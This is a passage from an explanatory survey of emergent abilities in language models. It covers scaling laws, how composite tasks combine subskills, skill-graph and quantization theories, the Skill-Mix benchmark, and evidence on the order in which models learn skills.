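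The total loss falls by a smaller factor with each tenfold increase in model size because the fast-improving steps soon contribute little to it, and the slower steps account for most of what remains. Suppose two steps start with a loss of 1 each, and each tenfold increase halves one loss and quarters the other. The total loss falls by a factor of 2.67 over the first increase, 2.4 over the second and 2.2 over the third. Success on the whole task still rises, from 14% to 47%, 73% and 87%.

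So multiplying steps that follow the law can't explain the acceleration on those five tasks. If the steps don't follow the law, their own curvature adds a second term, the weighted average of how much each step's line bends, so the whole task can accelerate only if at least one step does. The logistic curve accelerates by this standard. A composite task made of logistic subskills would too, but the acceleration would come from the subskills, not from multiplying them.

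Averaging over questions could also make progress appear to accelerate. If two questions follow the law at the same speed but one has ten times the loss of the other, average success can rise from 31% to 43%, 58% and 74% as both losses halve three times. The loss calculated from those averages falls by factors of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, even though each question's loss halves every time. Hu and colleagues fitted averages over 20 questions per task, reasoning that questions written to test one skill might not vary in difficulty.

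They preferred a different explanation, involving circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. Suppose that several circuits can each solve the task, each follows the law, and the best one determines the success rate. Then:

$$F = \min_i\,(a_i\ln c_i - a_i x)$$

Each circuit plots as a straight line, and F follows whichever line is lowest. The lower edge of a set of straight lines can bend only downward, so improvement accelerates. Small models depend on a circuit that works early but improves slowly, and in larger models a faster-improving circuit overtakes it.

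A softened version with two circuits fitted the data better than the law. But it has four adjustable numbers instead of two and was fitted to at most seven model sizes, so a better fit isn't surprising. Hu and colleagues didn't look for the circuits inside the models, and they describe their check as superficial.

### Jumps under continuous scores

All-or-nothing scoring does not explain every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found some that remained under a continuous score. They trained more than 30 models and plotted the models' performance on 12 tests against training loss. On eight tests, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which were exams and math problems in English and Chinese, it stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two sets of exam questions, they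 also measured the probability that the models assigned to the right option, and the turning point remained.

Du and colleagues also challenged the use of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's predicted probabilities. Lower scores are better. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5 on average, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, though neither knows anything about the questions. A smooth fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would therefore show only that models had learned to spread their probabilities across the options. Du and colleagues suspect that in the results where jumps seemed to vanish, only the largest LaMDA model had done better than giving every option an equal probability.

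These results are stronger evidence for a threshold than for a sudden jump, since performance rose gradually after the turning point. They are also consistent with the product rule. Choosing an option takes a single token, but it can require reading the question, knowing the fact and following the answer format, so a continuous score for that token still measures the whole task.

Baherwani and colleagues examined a model's internals during such a jump. In their repetition task, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. Copying attention patterns from the later version into the earlier one recovered most of the improvement, so the jump reflected a real change in the model. The task is also composite, even though its answer is a single token. But the models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple.

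A flat stretch can also occur because opposite trends on easy and hard questions cancel out, rather than because subskills are missing. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models on a continuous measure and sorted questions by difficulty. Persian question answering now improved smoothly, but arithmetic and the MMLU exam still rose sharply. Before the rise, performance on hard questions got worse with scale and then recovered, while performance on easy ones improved and then got worse, so overall performance stayed roughly flat.

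One hard question asked where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right option a probability of only 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without "doesn't". *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) concludes that predicting multiple-choice scores requires predicting how much probability models will give to specific wrong answers.

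A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) describes groups of similar predictions whose loss fell smoothly during training. When the researchers split that loss into components, they found that some had changed suddenly. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it is still unclear which jumps in behavior reflect changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

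### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Zhao and colleagues offer a third explanation, in which each model either learns an ability or doesn't, and scale gradually improves the odds. In an addition experiment, they trained 200 models at each size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. At many sizes, the models split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The share that scored above 20% mostly grew gradually with size. Someone who trained only one model at each size would see a jump when the result happened to switch from one group to the other. In a similar experiment on counting, with the same data and settings, some random seeds produced a nearly straight capability curve and others a sudden jump.

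Exact match could exaggerate such a split. On a 40-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right 99.9% of the time succeeds 96% of the time, while one at 95% per digit succeeds only 13% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured the highest loss on any token in each answer, which is continuous, and still found two groups. In their experiment with partly reset models, loss on MMLU questions also formed two groups, but loss on the training data formed a single smooth cluster.

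In the addition experiment, no model succeeded until the networks had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads (the components that produce attention patterns) per layer. Some runs then abruptly began to succeed, at sizes well below those at which most runs did. This suggests that the minimum model size for an ability can be much smaller than the size at which people first notice it.

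Training many models of the same size helps to separate this account from the product rule. If subskills improve gradually and similarly in every run, the product rule predicts that the models will have similar, intermediate success rates. Two distinct groups of models are evidence against that version of the rule. But the rule could still give the probability that a run succeeds, if runs acquire each subskill independently of the others. Testing this would require measuring each subskill in every run. That is feasible for small models, but training the largest ones many times would be far too expensive.

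## Random-graph theories of how language models come to combine skills

A language model's average loss shows little about which skills or combinations of skills the model has learned. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) approached this problem with random graphs, networks whose links form by chance. Their method doesn't require a list of skills or an account of how a model combines them.

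In these theories, one side of the graph contains skills and the other contains pieces of text. A link means that understanding the text requires the skill. Each text requires k skills, drawn independently at random from the full list.

The theory tests understanding with hypothetical multiple-choice questions inserted into each text. One example uses a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To say who feared violence, a reader has to work out what "they" refers to, understand "because", and know something about councilmen and demonstrations. Language models from around 2016 did little better than guess on such questions.

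A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts requiring that skill for which it answers the questions correctly. Competence on a pair of skills is the same share among texts that require both. This measure is strict because a model that fails a text through one weak skill loses credit for all k skills the text requires.

The theory connects to scaling laws through the reducible loss, which is the part of the loss that a better model could remove. The rest is unavoidable because nobody can know exactly which word a writer will choose next. Arora and Goyal assume that the reducible loss closely tracks how badly the model does on the inserted questions, so scaling up lowers the share of texts that the model can fail.

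### How far errors can concentrate

Suppose that a model fails 10% of texts. Arora and Goyal point out that its failure rate can differ from skill to skill. The model learned from similar texts, so the ones it fails aren't a random sample, and its errors may depend on which skills a text requires. If all skills are equally common, the failure rate averages 10% across skills, but it could be 100% for some and lower for the rest.

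This unevenness has a limit. If each text requires eight random skills, a model that completely lacked 1.3% of all skills would fail 10% of texts. Each failed text also involves other skills, drawn at random from the whole list, so a model that fails a small share of texts can't be doing badly on a large share of skills.

Theorem 8 in the paper turns this into a guarantee that holds whichever texts the model fails. Let θ be the share of texts that it fails. At least a share 1 − α of skills will have a failure rate of no more than βθ, provided that:

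$$k\theta\,D(\alpha\beta\,\|\,\alpha) > H(\theta)$$

This is a compact form of the paper's condition, with:

$$H(\theta) = -\theta\log_2\theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$$

$$D(b\,\|\,\alpha) = b\log_2\frac{b}{\alpha} + (1-b)\log_2\frac{1-b}{1-\alpha}$$

The proof counts the ways that the guarantee could break. With T texts, there are about 2 to the power H(θ)T ways to choose which ones fail. The failed texts have kθT links to skills. If we single out any share α of the skills, about a share α of those links should lead to them. The chance that a share αβ do so instead is about 2 to the power −kθT × D(αβ‖α). When the condition holds, multiplying the number of choices by this chance gives almost zero, so it is nearly certain that no choice of failed texts breaks the guarantee. (The number of ways to single out the skills barely matters, because the theory assumes far fewer skills than texts.)

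If a model fails 10% of texts and each text requires eight skills, the condition holds for α = 20% and β just over 3, so at least 80% of skills have a competence of 69% or more. The guaranteed competence rises to 76% if each text requires 16 skills and falls to 60% if each requires four. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model should learn skills more effectively from complex text than from simple text, if the loss falls equally fast on both.

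### Why pairs lag by a factor of ten

To extend the guarantee to groups of k′ skills, Arora and Goyal join k′ random texts into one long text. The long text requires k × k′ random skills, which we can treat as k random groups of k′ skills. The model fails a long text if it fails any part of it, so it fails long texts at most k′ times as often as short ones. If scaling up divides the loss by k′, the limit on long-text failures is therefore the same as the old limit for short texts. The larger model then has the same guarantee for groups of k′ skills as the smaller model had for single skills (Corollary 13).

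Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula from 2022, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves the reducible loss. A tenfold increase therefore brings pairs of skills to the level that single skills had before it. Groups of four reach that level after a 100-fold increase, and groups of eight after a 1,000-fold increase. These are upper limits on the increase needed, since real models may do better than the theory guarantees.

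The product rule gives almost the same answer. If each skill fails with probability e before scaling up and e/k′ afterward, a group of k′ independent skills then fails with probability:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{e}{k'}\right)^{k'} \approx e$$

When e is 10%, this comes to 9.8% for pairs and 9.6% for groups of four. The match is looser when e is large. At 50%, for example, pairs fail 44% of the time. Arora and Goyal don't need to assume independence, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances. As with the exponential curve that never steepens, the argument gives a reason for combinations to appear later, but not more abruptly.

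However, this theory doesn't supply the success rate of a skill by itself, which the product rule requires. It measures competence at a skill on texts that also require k − 1 other skills. If every skill worked independently with probability p, competence would be p to the power k for single skills, pairs and larger groups.

Arora and Goyal were particularly interested in combinations of skills that a model has never seen. If there are 10,000 skills and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at most of them individually, their argument implies that a larger model trained on 10 trillion tokens would be good at most combinations of eight. There are more than 10²⁷ such combinations, so the training data could include at most a tiny fraction of them.

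In "A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models", Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks rises gradually, though the improvement can look like a quick transition on a logarithmic axis. Their theory takes scaling laws as given, so it doesn't explain how training produces any skill. Its guarantees cover only text like the training data.

The least realistic assumption is probably that texts draw their skills independently. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes skill combinations as following a power law, with a few very common combinations and many rare ones. Arora and Goyal allow some skills to be more common than others and allow separate bodies of text for subjects such as math and news, but they still assume that skills mix at random within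 each body. If skills cluster instead, errors could concentrate on a few skills more than Theorem 8 allows.

### Thresholds in learning and linking skills

*A Mathematical Theory for Learning Semantic Languages by Abstract Learners* (Liao, Chang and Hong, 2024) uses similar graphs to derive a true threshold. Its idealized learner can learn a skill only from a text where every other skill is already familiar. Each skill learned leaves fewer unfamiliar skills in other texts, which can make more skills learnable and start a cascade.

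Let c be the average number of skills per text, R the number of training texts per skill, and u the share of skills that the learner never picks up. A text has no other unfamiliar skills with probability e^(−cu), and each skill appears in cR texts on average. The chance that none of those texts helps is therefore:

$$u = e^{-cR\,e^{-cu}}$$

When texts average four skills each, the share of skills learned jumps from 30% to 99.7% as R, the number of texts per skill, passes about 1.47. At the same point, the share of new texts that the learner can't fully understand drops from 94% to about 1%. A learner that can handle two unfamiliar skills at once reaches its threshold at only about 0.5 texts per skill. If texts average fewer than about 2.7 skills, the learner that can handle only one unfamiliar skill at a time improves without any jump.

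In *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus in Language Models*, Nayak and Varshney (2024) object that a threshold in texts per skill doesn't match the usual meaning of emergence, which concerns model size. In their own theory, a model first learns concepts (much like the quanta of the quantization theory) from texts, and then acquires skills from concepts. Two skills become linked when they have appeared together often enough and the model has the more basic skills that both require.

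They also assume that if a model can combine skill A with B, and B with C, it can combine A with C. The model can then do a task when a path of links joins all the skills the task requires.

When links are scarce, they join skills only into small clusters. Once skills average more than one link each, a giant connected component forms, meaning a single cluster that contains a sizable share of all skills. Let d be the average number of links per skill and g the share of skills in the giant component. A skill is outside it only if none of its links leads into it, which gives:

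$$g = 1 - e^{-dg}$$

If d is 1 or less, the only solution is g = 0. For a task that requires m skills, accuracy is at least g^m, the chance that all m skills are in the giant component.

| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant component | Minimum accuracy, 5 skills | Minimum accuracy, 10 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
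| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The last step is the product rule again, but g behaves differently from the subskill success rates in earlier examples. A logistic curve is never exactly zero, so a sufficiently large test would detect some success at any scale. In a very large graph, g really is zero until the threshold, and then it starts to rise at once. (With a limited number of skills, the corner is rounded.)

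Requiring several skills makes this threshold harder to see. If accuracy equals the minimum, a test with a resolution of 1% first detects success on a five-skill task at about 1.27 links per skill, well after the giant component has formed. The start of the measured curve would look as smooth as a curve for any other product of probabilities. To find evidence for the threshold, researchers would have to test the links directly by checking which pairs of skills a model can combine.

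Nayak and Varshney's accuracy curves look like steps when a task draws on skills at one level of difficulty. They get the smoother curves that researchers usually observe by averaging over tasks that require skills at many levels, each with its own threshold. If the levels fall into separate groups, accuracy rises, stays flat and rises again. They infer that a plateau may be a sign of another jump to come. This is possible under their assumptions, but they chose the number of skill levels and the linking rules in their examples for illustration, so the theory can't yet be used to predict whether a particular plateau will end. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) applies a similar skill graph to the computation that a model uses while answering.

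The best experimental support comes from a much simpler setting, an artificial language. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sentences from this language. Besides grammar, it had rules about which properties belong to which things, just as a man can walk but a telephone can't. Once a network had learned these general structures, its performance on several narrower tasks suddenly began to improve.

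They compared this to percolation, in which scattered links join into a giant component. If random links connect E things to K properties, the giant component appears at roughly √(EK) links, so quadrupling the number of properties only doubles the number of links needed. The square-root rule predicted how the point of sudden improvement shifted when they changed the language. That prediction is more convincing than a steep curve fitted afterward, but it depended on knowing the structure of the language in advance, which nobody knows for English. The simultaneous improvement also doesn't rule out the product rule, which likewise predicts that tasks sharing a weak subskill will improve together.

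### Testing combinations with Skill-Mix

Arora and Goyal's work led to a test of whether language models can combine skills on request. For *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) chose 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and self-serving bias, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. Each question uses k skills and one topic, all picked at random. The model must write a sensible passage of at most k − 1 sentences that is about the topic and illustrates every skill. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes per question on average with four skills.

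Another language model grades the answers. The table shows how often models got full marks when GPT-4 was the grader, with each score based on 100 combinations. The stricter version gives no credit for a skill if the passage mentions it by name, and leaves out 17 common skills.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
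| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2, 70 billion parameters | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

On the standard version, each extra skill multiplied GPT-4's success rate by between 0.69 and 0.81, roughly the steady decline the product rule predicts for equally difficult skills. Results on the stricter version fit the rule less well, because success fell by a factor of four when the number of skills rose from four to five.

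The absolute scores are less trustworthy than the pattern. Each combination counts the best of three attempts, so success on a single attempt would be lower. The scores also depend heavily on the grader. When LLaMA-2 did the grading, its own score on two skills was 90% instead of 28%, and Yu and colleagues found GPT-4 more reliable. Human graders disagreed with one another by more than their average differed from GPT-4's grade, so they weren't an easy alternative.

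Arora and Goyal calculate that the number of skills a model can combine should double with each tenfold increase in scale. The LLaMA-2 models are only a loose check on this, because they all had the same training data, while Arora and Goyal assume that data and model size grow together. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters raised success at combining two skills from 5% to 28%, but success at combining three rose only from 0% to 2%.

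Could GPT-4 have been repeating passages from its training data? Yu and colleagues estimated how many of the possible combinations that data could contain. In the stricter version, they put the average frequency of a skill at no more than 1.44% of sentences and that of a topic at no more than 0.22%, in a collection of up to 50 billion sentences. For five skills, the expected number of matching passages per combination is at most:

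$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07$$

At most about 7% of combinations could therefore have appeared in the training data. GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so even if it had memorized every combination that appeared, at least 5 of those 12 percentage points must come from new ones. For six skills, at most 0.1% could have appeared, and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%.

The six-skill result is much stronger than the five-skill one. With only 100 combinations, a score of 12% has a margin of error of about 6 points, enough to account for most of the five-skill gap. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) put the five-skill limit at 11%, assuming 2 trillion training tokens, but acknowledge that GPT-4 may have had more.

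Both estimates also apply the product rule to the training data, which assumes that skills occur independently in text. Yu and colleagues checked this assumption only for pairs of skills. If some kinds of writing are full of rhetorical devices, combinations of five or six could be much more common than the product rule predicts. The error would still have to be a factor of about 80 to account for all of GPT-4's six-skill successes.

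### Learning to combine

Zhao, Kaur and colleagues also tested whether small models can learn from examples how to combine skills. They used nearly 14,000 successful Skill-Mix answers by GPT-4 for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. No answer combined more than three skills. The table compares a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model's scores on literary and rhetorical skills with the product rule's predictions, which are the squares of the model's single-skill scores.

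| Examples used in fine-tuning | One skill | Pairs, predicted | Pairs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 27% | 17% |
| Single skills | 87% | 76% | 15% |
| Single skills and pairs | 88% | 77% | 50% |
| Up to three skills | 89% | 79% | 51% |

Training on single skills made the model much better at each one but no better at using two together. Its composition gap, the amount by which its score on pairs fell below the product rule's prediction, grew to 61 percentage points. Adding examples of pairs to the training then more than tripled its success on pairs while barely changing its single-skill score. Combining skills therefore seems to require something that the single-skill test doesn't measure.

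The test allows only one sentence whether it asks for one skill or two, which may explain part of the gap. But staying on topic and making sense count toward every score, so squaring the single-skill score counts them twice, which should make the prediction too low. A different model, Mistral 7B, did gain from single-skill examples alone. Its success on pairs rose from 18% to 43%, still far below the 90% that the product rule predicts.

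The improvement carried over to new combinations of skills. The training examples that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical skills, but LLaMA-2's success rate at combining three skills from other categories, such as logic and physical knowledge, rose from 4% to 37%. Mistral's success rate with five such skills rose from 1% to 13%, though its training examples combined at most three. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues call this a meta-skill, and point out that it goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory, in which a model can combine only as many skills as its training texts do. But both models had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary text, so fine-tuning may have drawn out an ability they partly had.

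Wei, Du and colleagues found a similar jump. They started with 4,000 single-skill examples and added 500 that combined two skills. The model's score on WildBench, a test of complex instructions that allows negative scores, rose from −22.75 to 23.91. Examples with more than two skills generally brought further, smaller gains.

*Skill Neologisms* (2026) comes close to testing Nayak and Varshney's assumption that links carry over. The researchers taught a small Llama model two kinds of argument, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, by adding a new token to its vocabulary for each. Some training examples combined one of these skills with other skills, but none combined the two. When the researchers used both tokens together, the model did well on both skills at once, as the assumption predicts. This result covers only one pair of skills in one small model.

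Newer models still lose some accuracy when they combine skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) compares models' accuracy on questions that require one skill with their accuracy on the same questions inside a long task that requires several. Every frontier model's accuracy fell by 4% to 10%, with the largest losses on planning. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only a few points, and less capable models generally lost more.

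Small losses in each skill add up. If five skills each work 95% of the time separately but 91% of the time within a larger task, the product of their success rates falls from 77% to 62%. The cause of these losses may also differ between tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes three obstacles: working through longer problems, switching between skills, and using results from much earlier in the problem. A graph that records only whether two skills are linked can't distinguish between these obstacles.

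## The quantization theory: skills learned one at a time

Arora and Goyal take scaling laws as given in their work on skill graphs. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues try to explain where those laws come from, and in their explanation the subskills themselves appear suddenly. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, each of which a model either has or lacks. They call these pieces quanta, after the packets of energy in physics. A quantum might be a single fact, or a procedure such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

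They also assume that models learn quanta in order of usefulness, starting with the ones that help most often in predicting text. The frequencies follow a power law, so the share of predictions that need the kth quantum on the list is:

$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

Here ζ(α + 1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1, and a larger α means that the most common quanta account for more of the predictions. Scaling up a model only moves it further down the list. (In the waiting-time model, by contrast, any missing subskill was equally likely to come next.)

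### A smooth loss from sudden jumps

Suppose that each prediction needs one quantum, and that the loss on it is b without the quantum and a with it. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of:

$$L_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The approximation replaces the sum with an integral. The part of the loss that a model can still remove falls as a power of n, which is the shape of a scaling law. The curve looks smooth because each jump is tiny. If α is 0.4, the 1,000th quantum matters for only about one prediction in 49,000.

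Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, so the number of quanta learned is proportional to model size N, and the removable loss falls as N to the power −α. For training data, they assume that a model needs some fixed number of examples of each quantum, so a quantum that is half as common needs twice as much data. The number of quanta learned then grows as the amount of data D to the power 1/(α + 1), and the removable loss falls as D to the power −α/(α + 1). They get the same exponent for training steps by assuming that learning time is inversely proportional to frequency.

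The theory was tested on an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. The input is a string of 600 ones and zeros. The first 500 digits contain a single one, whose position indicates which of 500 subtasks to do. Each subtask is to determine whether three particular digits among the last 100 contain an odd or even number of ones. The network has to find the three digits from examples, and knowing only two of them is useless, because the third can always flip the answer. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4.

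The average loss fell roughly as a power law with network size, training time and the amount of data, but the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more common subtasks. The exponents matched the predictions less well. A subtask one-tenth as common took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than ten times, and the loss fell with training steps at an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29.

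### Looking for quanta in a language model

The experiment shows that a smooth loss curve can hide many jumps when the data has the right structure. To check whether ordinary text has this structure, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens benefit from several quanta, each helping a little. They acknowledge that gradual learning would be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because there was only one training run per size.

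They also tried to find the quanta directly. For each token, they calculated the gradient of the loss, which describes how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss. If a model predicts two tokens using the same internal mechanism, their gradients should be similar. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, then sorted them into clusters with similar gradients. Many clusters made sense. One contained different numbers that each continued a sequence.

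If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the theory's power law. The Pythia models' loss fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 0.083, which implies a slope of −1.08 when cluster size is plotted against rank on logarithmic axes. The measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues consider this compatible with the prediction because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

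This is weak support. On a parity network whose true slope was −1.4, the method gave about −1.1, an error nearly twice as large as the mismatch in the language model. Most of the clusters also grouped predictions of the same token, and word frequencies in English already follow a power law with a slope near −1. Cluster sizes could therefore fit the theory even if there were no quanta.

The scaling law doesn't prove the quantization theory either. Other theories explain power laws by a network's gradually improving approximation of a smooth function, and *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* derives both explanations from one model of the data.

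### What the theory implies for composite tasks

Michaud and colleagues suggest that performance jumps if a task depends on one quantum or on several that are close together on the list, and improves gradually if the quanta are spread out. The second half of this holds only if each quantum helps by itself. On an all-or-nothing task, the spread makes no difference. (The rest of this subsection is worked out here from the theory's assumptions and isn't in the paper.)

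Suppose a task needs the quanta ranked 10, 200 and 5,000. The model's success rate stays at zero until it learns the 5,000th. With α = 0.4, that takes about 6,000 times as much data as learning the 10th and 91 times as much as learning the 200th. If the task also needed more quanta from the top of the list, success wouldn't come any later, because the model would already have learned them.

The product rule returns when we average over many tasks. Suppose that each task draws m quanta independently at random, with each quantum's chance of being drawn equal to its frequency. The chance that a model has any one of them is the total frequency of the quanta it has learned. The share of tasks it can do is therefore:

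$$P = (p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n)^m$$

| Quanta learned | Frequency covered | Share of 5-quantum tasks solved | Share of 10-quantum tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 51% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 77% | 59% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 82% |

Each task in this table goes from unsolved to solved in a single step, but the share of tasks solved rises slowly, so the score on a benchmark made of such tasks would appear to rise smoothly.

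Once a model has covered most of the frequency, the formula becomes:

$$P \approx e^{-mAn^{-\alpha}}, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

This is the exponential curve that never gets steeper on a logarithmic axis. So if a task needs ten quanta instead of one, the curve only shifts to the right, by a factor of about 316 when α is 0.4.

The result depends on how often tasks need each quantum. If each task needs m quanta, drawn evenly from a list of K, a model that has learned n of them solves a share (n/K)^m of the tasks. Raising that share from 10% to 90% takes nine times as many quanta when m is 1, but only 1.25 times as many when m is 10. Scores on a benchmark full of rare skills could therefore rise much more steeply than scores on one where skills are as common as in ordinary text.

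### Why a single skill can take off

The quantization theory assumes that quanta arrive abruptly but doesn't explain how training causes this. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) supplies a mechanism. The paper's idealized network has a ready-made function for each parity subtask and only has to learn how strongly to use it. That strength is the product of two parameters, one from each layer.

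Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why the two layers matter. Training changes each parameter at a rate proportional to the other. Both start small, so they change slowly at first, but growth in one speeds up growth in the other. Learning slows again only when the error is nearly gone. A single layer has no such feedback, and it learns fastest at the start.

Let s be the strength of skill k as a fraction of its final value, and s₀ its starting value. After training for time t:

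$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{s_0} - 1\right)e^{-r\,p_k t}}$$

Here r depends on the learning rate and the size of the target output. This is a logistic curve in time, with its midpoint at ln(1/s₀ − 1)/(r pₖ), so a skill one-tenth as common takes ten times as long to reach its midpoint. If a skill starts at a thousandth of its final strength, training time has to slightly less than double for the skill to rise from 10% to 90%. Without the second layer, and starting from zero, training time has to increase 22-fold for the same rise.

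A real network has to discover the parity functions, which slows it down. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues allowed for this with one adjustable number, which they fitted to a network learning a single skill. The formula then predicted when a two-layer network would learn each of five skills. This tests the formula better than fitting every curve separately would, although they knew the full list of skills in advance.

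### Skills that fall like dominoes

In the solvable model, skills don't affect one another, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Physics of Skill Learning* that they can compete. They trained a network on two unrelated parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, and rapid progress on it began only after the network finished learning the common one.

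They trace this "Domino effect" to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. In one simple optimizer, every parameter moves by the same amount at each step, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down. Until the network has learned the common skill, that skill's larger gradient determines nearly all of those directions. Then that gradient almost disappears, and the rarer skill can progress at full speed. Adam, a standard optimizer, behaved somewhere between this optimizer and ordinary gradient descent, where the gradients simply add up.

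Their Domino model is the extreme case of this effect. Each skill is far more common than the next, and the network learns them in order, spending the same time t₀ on each, so it finishes the kth skill at time kt₀. In this model, the network takes 500 times as long to finish the 5,000th skill as the 10th, compared with 6,000 times as long when learning time is inversely proportional to frequency. The network would still learn a task that needs a rare skill late, but not nearly as late.

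The two models also predict different scaling laws. The Domino model predicts the same exponent for model size and training steps, while the quantization theory predicts a smaller one for steps. Liu and colleagues cite two analyses of the Chinchilla results. In both, the exponent for size is about 0.34, but the exponent for steps is 0.28 in one and 0.37 in the other. Given a size exponent of 0.34, the quantization theory would predict 0.25 for steps. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments on multitask sparse parity, the best-performing settings of Adam mostly gave exponents between the two models' predictions.

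### When one skill builds on another

How soon a network learns a skill can depend on how common the skill is, on competition from other skills and, for a composite skill, on how soon the network learns its parts. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the parity of digits 1 and 2, the parity of digits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four together. It began to learn the third task just as it finished learning the first two. When they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated digits, learning took much longer, so the network must have been reusing what it had learned from the pairs.

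The product rule clearly fails here. It predicts near-perfect success on the composite task once the network has mastered both parts, but at that point the network was only starting to learn the task. Having the parts made the composite task easier to learn but didn't immediately give the network the ability to do it.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested a harder version, compositional multitask sparse parity, in which several subtasks can be active at once and the answer is the parity of all their digits together. With four subtasks of four digits each, the composite task is a parity of 16 digits. They trained 40 networks on an equal mix of the composite task and its four parts, and 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples. None of the 40 networks trained on the composite task alone did.

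Learning a parity from scratch gets exponentially harder as the number of digits grows. A network that has already learned the four parts only has to find the parity of four intermediate answers. Networks with a second hidden layer, where this last step could take place, learned the composite task much faster than networks with only one. The researchers call the task "fairly contrived" and note that many specialized systems, such as self-driving cars, don't need broad training.

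### The order of learning in real language models

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, looked for a common order in which language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learn skills. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 composite tasks, such as doing that and then writing the result in capitals. They tested about 20 saved versions of each model and recorded when the model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task.

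Even models from different developers learned skills in a similar order. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. Copying came first, and tasks with several steps of arithmetic or reasoning came late. This fits the quantization theory's idea of a shared list, but the orders agreed much less when the researchers set each threshold relative to a model's own best score.

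In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its parts, which the product rule also predicts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its parts, and in three cases before both. These 22 cases contradict both theories if the task needs those parts, so the models may not have needed them in the form that the researchers tested. The three cases where the composite emerged before both parts all involved giving the first letter of a word.

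Earlier training, as well as frequency, can affect when a model learns a skill. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a small language model on formal logic before ordinary text. In runs of about 100 billion tokens, the model reached an average of 80% on 17 of the same tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of ordinary text than a model without the logic training. Both models were trained on the same ordinary text, so the skills were equally common in it.

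### Telling the two explanations apart

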